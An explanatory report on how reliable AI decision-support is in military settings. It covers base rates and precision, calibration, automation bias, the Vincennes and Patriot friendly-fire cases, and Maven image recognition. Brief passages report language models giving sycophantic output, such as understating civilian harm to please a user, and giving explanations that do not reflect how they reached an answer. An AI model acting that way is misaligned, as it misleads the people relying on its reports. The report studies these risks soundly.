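# How reliable are AI decision-support recommendations in military and security settings?

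## What decision-support systems do and what makes a recommendation reliable

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a classification or a proposed action, which the person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such software to the 1970s, when it relied on decision trees that specialists built by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a typical task for an older system, which is to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is fixed, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check that answer by repeating the calculation.

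Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which software extracts statistical patterns from large numbers of examples. Armed forces use it, or are trying it out, to find vehicles in satellite images and to sift intercepted communications. They also use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write in ordinary language, to summarise reports and draft plans. Nobody can check these systems' outputs by redoing the calculations by hand. A person still makes the final decision, at least formally, so it matters both how often the recommendation is right and whether the person can tell when it is wrong.

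The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison doesn't show whether the 20 were right as often as the 2,000. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every American combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations around the world) held licences for it.

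### From sensor to decision

Data goes through several stages of processing between a sensor and a decision, and each stage can go wrong on its own. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the software gathers data such as sensor reports, imagery, weather, logistics records and social media into one organised store. It uses this store to generate information for each user's job, lets users build their own displays, shares the store with other headquarters and automates much of the paperwork that follows a decision. It also connects directly to older military systems, such as the one that sends fire orders to artillery units. This prevents the errors staff make when copying data from one screen to another, but it lets a wrong coordinate, once somebody has approved it, reach the guns without anyone retyping it and noticing the mistake.

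In their 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how decision support might work with the most capable current models. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social-media posts by local residents into a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and estimated civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. The revised option involves a bomb with a larger blast radius, so a commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

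The commander in that story makes a real decision, but chooses among options the software generated, about a target the software ranked, and never sees the vehicles it ranked too low to show. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support", which implies that the software strengthens human judgement. Whether it does has to be established case by case. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If a recommendation depends on five steps, each right 95% of the time, and any one error spoils the result, the recommendation is right about 77% of the time. To find the bad step, a reviewer needs provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and how it was altered.

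What counts as an error depends on what the tool does. When a tool identifies objects, there is a right answer (a vehicle either is a tank or is not), so testers can collect images, establish what each one shows and count the mistakes. A tool that summarises can leave out the one report that mattered or include something that no report contained, and the only sure way to find out is to read the originals, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Tools that propose courses of action, the military term for candidate plans put before a commander, are the hardest to score, because a sound plan can fail when the enemy does something unexpected and a poor one can succeed by luck. Commanders also carry out only one plan, so nobody learns how the others would have gone.

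Wood and colleagues make a similar distinction between software that processes intelligence and software that recommends targets, and argue that criticisms of one type of system often do not apply to another. Commercial products are hard to classify this way. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues use as an example, combines image recognition, text analysis and a box for typing questions in plain language. Readers can learn little from an accuracy figure for such a product unless they know which of its functions the testers measured.

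### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of all a system's answers that are correct, while precision is the share of its positive identifications that are correct. The two can differ greatly because of the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything examined.

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

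| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as military | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of about 95%. But only 90 of the 585 vehicles it flags are military, a precision of about 15%. A commander who struck every flagged vehicle would hit more than five civilian vehicles for each military one. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 99% of the vehicles are civilian, so a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

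In symbols, if $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of real targets that the detector finds and $f$ the share of everything else that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With a base rate of 50%, as at a depot where half the vehicles are military, the same detector has a precision of about 95%. To reach 90% precision in the original survey while still finding 90 of the 100 military vehicles, it could raise no more than 10 false alarms among the 9,900 civilian vehicles, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A single percentage for a targeting tool is therefore hard to interpret unless the official or vendor quoting it also says what it measures and how rare the targets were in the test.

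### Confidence and reliability

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. These scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated system has an average gap of zero.

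Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check. A system that is right 90% of the time and attaches 90% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find the 10% that are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure discrimination separately. They take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence. In practice, confidence scores are often poor. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can produce wrong labels with high confidence, and that militaries generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically.

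Reliability is broader than any of these numbers. It means how consistently a system gives correct output under the conditions in which it is used, not only those in which it was tested. For example, two image classifiers might each be right 80% of the time, but one fails on every night-time image and no others, while the other fails on a random fifth of all images. A unit can avoid the first classifier's errors by not using it after dark, but no similar rule would avoid the second's.

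Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad failures get. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. These were general-purpose AI agents rather than military products, so the finding is more a warning about method than an estimate of any weapon system's reliability. They leave safety out of their overall average because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents, where most failures are harmless and a few are disastrous.

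### When a human check helps

The usual answer to an imperfect system is to have a person review its output. Whether this helps is partly a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases, an operator working alone is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The system makes 1,000 recommendations. The operator sets aside 200 at random to decide without its help and accepts the other 800. Of the accepted recommendations, 720 are right, as are 160 of the operator's own decisions. Joint accuracy is therefore 88%, two percentage points lower than the system's accuracy alone.

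Now suppose that the same 200 overrides include all 100 of the system's errors. The 800 accepted recommendations are then all correct, the operator gets 160 of the other 200 right, and joint accuracy rises to 96%. The operator's skill and override rate are unchanged, so the gain comes from which recommendations the operator overrides.

Overrides are riskier on yes-or-no questions, because overriding an answer means reversing it. Reversing a wrong answer fixes an error but reversing a right one creates an error, so the operator's check improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides fall on the system's errors. Reversing 200 recommendations at random would cut accuracy to 74%. The assumption that the operator's errors are independent of the system's is also optimistic, because an operator who looks at the same blurred image as the software will often be wrong about the same vehicle.

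The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. To do this, an operator needs a way to tell the two cases apart, such as a confidence score that tends to be higher for correct recommendations than for incorrect ones, a second source of information, or knowledge of where the system tends to fail. Without any of these, it is better not to override a system that is more accurate than the operator, and requiring human approval mainly determines who is responsible for the decision.

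### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Following an excellent system most of the time is sensible, so frequent reliance alone isn't bias. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, which are acting on a system's wrong advice, from omission errors, which are failing to act because a system raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military decision-making, still uses this distinction.

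Research on cockpit automation in the 1990s included an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button in response to 100 events during the session. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

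Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, however, they gave more correct responses than unaided students, 88.7 against 83.7. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people without an aid outperformed people with a very reliable but imperfect one. In the NASA study, this was true for the events that the aid got wrong, but not over the whole session.

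The aid alone would have been right on 88 of the 100 events, and the students who used it added less than one correct response per hundred. They corrected between five and six of the aid's errors, but they also overrode it on about five events where it was right, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. The aid was wrong in slightly more than half of the cases where they overrode it, far more than the 12% or so expected if they had overridden it at random.

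The typical student followed the aid despite underestimating its reliability, so excessive faith does not fully explain the result. On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. Those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer errors. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

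Skitka also tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling students they must verify the aid's directives or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. Most of these participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the results are limited evidence about trained crews, though Skitka reports that a parallel simulation with pilots also found the bias in two-person crews.

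The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, also finds automation bias in work with AI tools, including medical diagnosis. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people must account for their decisions. Remedies with some support include giving users accurate expectations of how a system performs and making them think slowly before they accept an answer.

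People can also err in the opposite direction by rejecting automated advice they should follow, which is called algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. In one task, predicting how well business students had done on their course, the model's forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at 0.53 and the human forecasts at 0.16. People who had watched the model work, and therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing human forecasters make larger mistakes did not put people off them in the same way.

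The two findings may differ because of how participants learned about errors, though neither set of experiments tested this directly. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the true answer after each practice forecast, so every error by the model was obvious. Skitka's students had to discover the aid's errors themselves by checking a gauge while busy with something else. If this difference explains the contrast, over-reliance is a particular concern for military users, who often learn the truth about a target late or never. Aversion would be more likely after a conspicuous failure in training.

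### Common sense, transfer and interpretability

Critics of military AI often say that it lacks common sense, does not transfer to new settings, and produces output nobody can explain. All three criticisms arose in response to narrow systems such as image classifiers, and some apply better than others to the language models of 2026.

Common sense is everyday background knowledge that lets a person notice when a conclusion does not fit the situation. An image classifier has essentially none. It turns pixels into a label and a score, and it treats a "missile launcher" in a school playground the same as one on an airfield. Language models are trained on text that contains a vast amount of ordinary knowledge, so a model that receives the location along with the image may well point out the mismatch. But their abilities are uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems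 that answer expert-level science questions but still fail at counting objects in a picture or reasoning about physical space. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of sycophancy, meaning output that favors the user's wishes over accuracy, such as a low estimate of civilian harm for a mission the user plainly wants to carry out.

Transfer is applying what was learned in one setting to another. It becomes difficult under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic example of a classifier that learned to find tanks in winter or European scenes and then has to find them in a desert. A classifier trained on sharp images can fail in the same way on blurred ones in combat. Language models are trained on far more varied material, and a user can describe a new situation to them in words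 without retraining them. But their transfer failures are harder to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues test whether an agent still succeeds after someone rephrases the request or changes a date format, which a person would handle easily. Broad training also does not supply data that hardly exist, such as records of how a particular enemy behaves in a major war.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how a model's internal workings produced its output. An image classifier gives no reasons, but its task is narrow enough for testers to map where it fails, and an analyst can check its output against the image. A language model can explain an answer fluently, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, cite research in which models gave justifications that matched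 users' expectations instead of the process behind the answer, and such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Language models therefore look easier to interpret than image classifiers but can be more misleading. Bengio and colleagues note that even developers often cannot meaningfully explain a model's behaviour or predict its specific failures.

### Judging whether a tool suits a task

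Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Probasco and colleagues offer commanders a framework for deciding whether to use a decision-support system for a given job. The framework covers the system's scope, its data, and the combination of human and machine.

A commander should know a system's scope, meaning what it is for and where developers have tested it. A model that finds flooded buildings in images of Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues separate predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the physics is well understood and the data apply directly. It is harder to predict whether a population will revolt. Even weather forecasts, with good physics and abundant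 measurements, are dependable for only about a week. More data can't remove every kind of uncertainty. A thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair without helping anyone predict the next toss, and "What will the enemy do?" is partly a question of that kind. The framework also raises concerns about all-purpose chatbots, because people are more likely to use a tool with no clear boundaries for things that nobody has tested.

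The data questions concern whether the training data can support the conclusion. Enemies hide their most valuable equipment and plant false information, and friendly units with poor communications may report their own positions inaccurately. Rare events also provide few examples. Probasco and colleagues say that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings, even if there are millions of social-media posts surrounding them. They consider traditional intelligence analysis more valuable when observations are that scarce.

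Under their third heading, Probasco and colleagues treat the operator and the software as a single system. They discuss pressure from the organisation as well as automation bias. A headquarters that buys software to save time may cut the staff who would have caught the software's errors, or start using it for everything because it is easy to use. They offer the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range, as a better model. It can fire automatically, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions and by a set procedure.

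Of the tools described above, the framework most supports using a vehicle detector that its developers have tested on the terrain where it will work, and least supports using software that forecasts an enemy's decisions. Summarising tools fall in between, and their suitability depends heavily on the reader. Probasco and colleagues would let a trained intelligence officer use one to condense reports, but not a senior commander who lacks the background to spot a missing indicator or an invented fact.

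The framework sets no thresholds, such as the precision required for a strike or the number of errors that should lead a unit to switch a system off. Those limits would differ between an ammunition forecast and a target list. Its recommendations are organisational: set conditions for each deployment, train and qualify operators, recertify units regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI, and document incidents. The other measures depend on documentation. Unless a unit records which recommendations were wrong and which ones its people overrode, it cannot calculate precision, check calibration or find out whether human review is catching errors or adding them.

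## Air defence: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had stored second-by-second data on tape, so investigators could compare what the system recorded with what the crew believed at the time, which is seldom possible. The data on the airliner's height and speed were correct, but the crew acted on false beliefs about the aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the software of American Patriot batteries reported incoming missiles that did not exist, and the batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. Both systems applied rules that engineers had written rather than learning from data, which makes their errors easier to trace than those of a machine-learning system.

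### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with missiles, displays and computers that track aircraft. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number, and an operator who selects the number sees the aircraft's course, speed and altitude on a small screen. The ship also sends a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Airliners reply in Mode III. Military aircraft can too, but they also have modes that airliners lack, including Mode II.

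Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Iranian air force shared the airfield with airlines and had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American ships had received warnings of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. An operator labelled the airliner's track "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Three minutes after take-off, the ship's identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

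| Minutes after take-off | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mode III code 6760 only; 6,160 feet, climbing | Mode II code 1100, "possible F-14" |
| 5 | 9,200 feet at 22 nautical miles, climbing | Some operators recalled the altitude starting to fall |
| 6 | 11,230 feet at 16 nautical miles, 371 knots | Correct altitude until about 15 miles, then reports of a descent |
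| 7 (launch) | 12,950 feet at 10 nautical miles, 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |

Fogarty traced the Mode II reading to a separate IFF display, which picks up replies only from the range its operator sets. The supervisor set it to the airliner's range as the plane left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, while the plane flew on. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so the display could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

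The altitude error reached Captain Will Rogers by word of mouth. He followed the battle on large screens that could not display live altitude, and he relied on an officer beside him for the air picture. That officer was listening to a petty officer who kept calling out, and by the end was shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The true altitude was on a small screen directly in front of the officer, but he passed the reports to Rogers without checking it. He told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Another crew member jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

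Investigators never fully explained why the petty officer reported a descent when his own screen would have shown a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced a fighter was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty thought he might also have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude. The 7,800 feet that one supervisor remembered was a genuine reading, but it came 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell toward the sea.

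The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation, which partly blames the software. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis then switched it to 4131, the number another ship was using, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. Five minutes after the airliner took off, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then was an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the ship later reported. The track-number fault that Fogarty ruled out was a different one, in which two aircraft carry the same number at once. A mix-up over numbers explains the wrong speed better than it explains the petty officer's repeated altitude calls, so both explanations may be partly right.

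The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the frigate's captain saw it climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar, and concluded that it was a civilian aircraft. He didn't pass this on because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. *What is Human in Judgment?*, which Kahn co-wrote, repeats the claim and presents the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output.

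The investigation supports the part about climbing but not the part about identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III reply was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one, since Iranian military aircraft used every mode and sometimes flew along civilian routes. Crowe added that without the F-14 report the track would have kept its "assumed hostile" label.

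So Aegis produced no "airliner" verdict for the crew to reject. Algorithm aversion also describes the crew's actions poorly. The officer advising Rogers never looked at the data, so he could not have weighed it against his colleague's report and preferred the report. The first mistake, identifying the aircraft as an F-14, came from trusting an instrument too readily.

American officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still closing on the ship, had not answered radio warnings and could have attacked from its true height. Rogers's earlier decision to hold fire favours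 Fogarty and Crist, because it shows that evidence could still change his mind. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but held off when the aircraft reached that point because his ship had detected no fighter radar.

Recent experience also gave the crew a misleading reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. However, at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in a single week that July.

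### A missile-defence mode among friendly aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence system, because the two offer almost the same levels of automation. Operators of either system can identify tracks by hand, let the software identify them, have it pick out threats for a person to engage, or let it fire unless a person stops it. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they could do this by hand even in an automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot.

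*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot late in that decade. He argues that near-total automation suited Safeguard, but that Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered airspace where ambiguous tracks are common. He calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they cannot handle such cases reliably. The automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step.

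The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight definite successes and one probable. But over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

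American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, for a precision of 82%. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, because nearly a fifth of the engagements were mistakes even though only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in a mistaken engagement. Precision also differed by type of target. All nine real missiles were ballistic, and the only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) was a British jet.

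### The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the F-16

The jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use around the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery.

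The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the airspace. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado. *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, puts the sequence from classification to destruction at three minutes.

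After this, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check again. The precaution failed on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic-missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

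The official account is harsher on the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command concluded in a summary that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft as a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley regards that judgement as hindsight. The published summary did not specify which procedures the soldiers broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether following them would have prevented the launch. Hawley's account does explain how the jet came to be hit.

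In the third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. According to a 2004 press story in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about failures of automated systems, the pilot received an alert that a radar was targeting his aircraft, wrongly assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The alert was accurate, since a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also reported.

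The Defense Science Board found three shortcomings behind the incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems also shared much less information than commanders often assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

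### Hawley on supervising automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootings. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that Vane worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation". In an email that led to the study, he asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

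Hawley, who worked on the study, doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Automation makes operators watch a system instead of controlling it, and people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and need time to work out what is happening, and an air-defence crew doesn't have that time. Their manual skills also fade from lack of use.

Hawley therefore thinks that automation often increases the need for training, because operators must understand how the software classifies a track and when its rules fail in order to know when to step in. After 1991, however, the Army shortened Patriot training, put less experienced people in the crews, and ran exercises that consisted largely of rote drills. He thinks this left the crews, like the software, unable to cope with unfamiliar situations. In his view, a supervised system is in practice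 fully automatic if its crew lacks adequate training.

*Patriot Wars* is a personal account by Hawley, who had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so it is not a neutral test of his theory. He concedes that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error will happen much better than when or how often. He does not oppose automation, and thinks that crews who interfere too much in a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

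### Too much trust or too few alternatives

Analysts usually conclude from the Patriot shootings that crews trusted the machine too much. Kahn and colleagues present the shootings as an example of automation bias, and note that in some of the incidents a person had confirmed the engagement. Hawley also lists over-reliance as a major cause, but adds that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

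The second point matters more for the Tornado. Skitka's students could check their aid against reliable gauges, but the Patriot crew had almost no way to tell a good classification from a bad one. Their IFF query returned nothing, their link to headquarters was poor and they had a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire, and waiting would have put their own battery at risk if the missile had been real. Waiting would still probably have saved the aircraft, because the Ministry of Defence found that the software would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the excessive trust was mainly on the part of the Army, which had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

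The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss listed eight contributory factors and concluded that a single encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* therefore goes too far in arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss.

Over-trust explains even less about the loss of the F/A-18. Commanders had already become wary of the automatic mode, which is why the launchers were on standby. The safeguard failed because making a launcher ready also released it to fire, and the officer either did not know that his batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery also described operators seeing spurious missile tracks and wondering whether they were real.

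*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the cause earlier, in how the military buys and develops software. One example is another Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Several of the problems above fit this explanation, including the Vincennes's large screens, which did not show altitude; its IFF display, which did not follow the selected aircraft; and Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode. In each case the design was a poor fit for the crew's work. Better training could have made up for some of this, but a crew in combat has little attention to spare for working around a display.

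### What changed

After the Vincennes shooting, the American command in the Gulf revised its radio warnings, which had not made clear to pilots which aircraft a ship was addressing. Fogarty recommended that the Navy put altitude on the large screens, find a way for the IFF display to follow the selected aircraft, and include simulated airliners in training. He recommended no punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Naval friendly fire still occurs. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg apparently shot down an American fighter by mistake over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024; both aviators ejected safely.

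The British inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. In Iraq, the US Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the F/A-18 was lost. This largely removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire, but no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

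The Defense Science Board called for working IFF, better information-sharing and more operator control over Patriot. Hawley reports that the Army came to accept that the system can be wrong. The Army added more checks on decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question a classification. But it did not make training substantially longer, and it kept moving people out of crews before they became fully proficient. In trials of Patriot software upgrades, crews still made the same sort of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

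## Project Maven's image recognition: accuracy when conditions change

Unlike Patriot, which follows rules written by people, Project Maven finds trucks in drone footage with rules that software derived from thousands of labelled pictures. These rules work best on pictures that resemble the labelled ones.

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, experts had advised the department to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Sorting video seemed to fit that advice, but Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that some of the founders had targeting in mind from the start.

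"Maven" now refers both to this image recognition and to the Maven Smart System, which uses it as one of many data feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The accuracy figures below cover only the image recognition.

### How a detector learns and how testers score it

To train a detector, people draw a box around each object in a large set of images and label it, for example as a "truck". The model then predicts boxes and labels for the same images. An automatic procedure measures how far these are from the human ones and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the model can predict boxes for images that nobody has labelled. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

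Good labels were hard to get. Maven first used volunteers from the armed services, whose work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms did better, though not uniformly. Manson told The Wire China that labelling problems persist, and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Wrong labels distort both the training and any test that scores the system against them.

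The detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and its users see only boxes above a chosen threshold. Testers usually count a box as correct if its label is right and it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The standard measure of overlap is

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}$$

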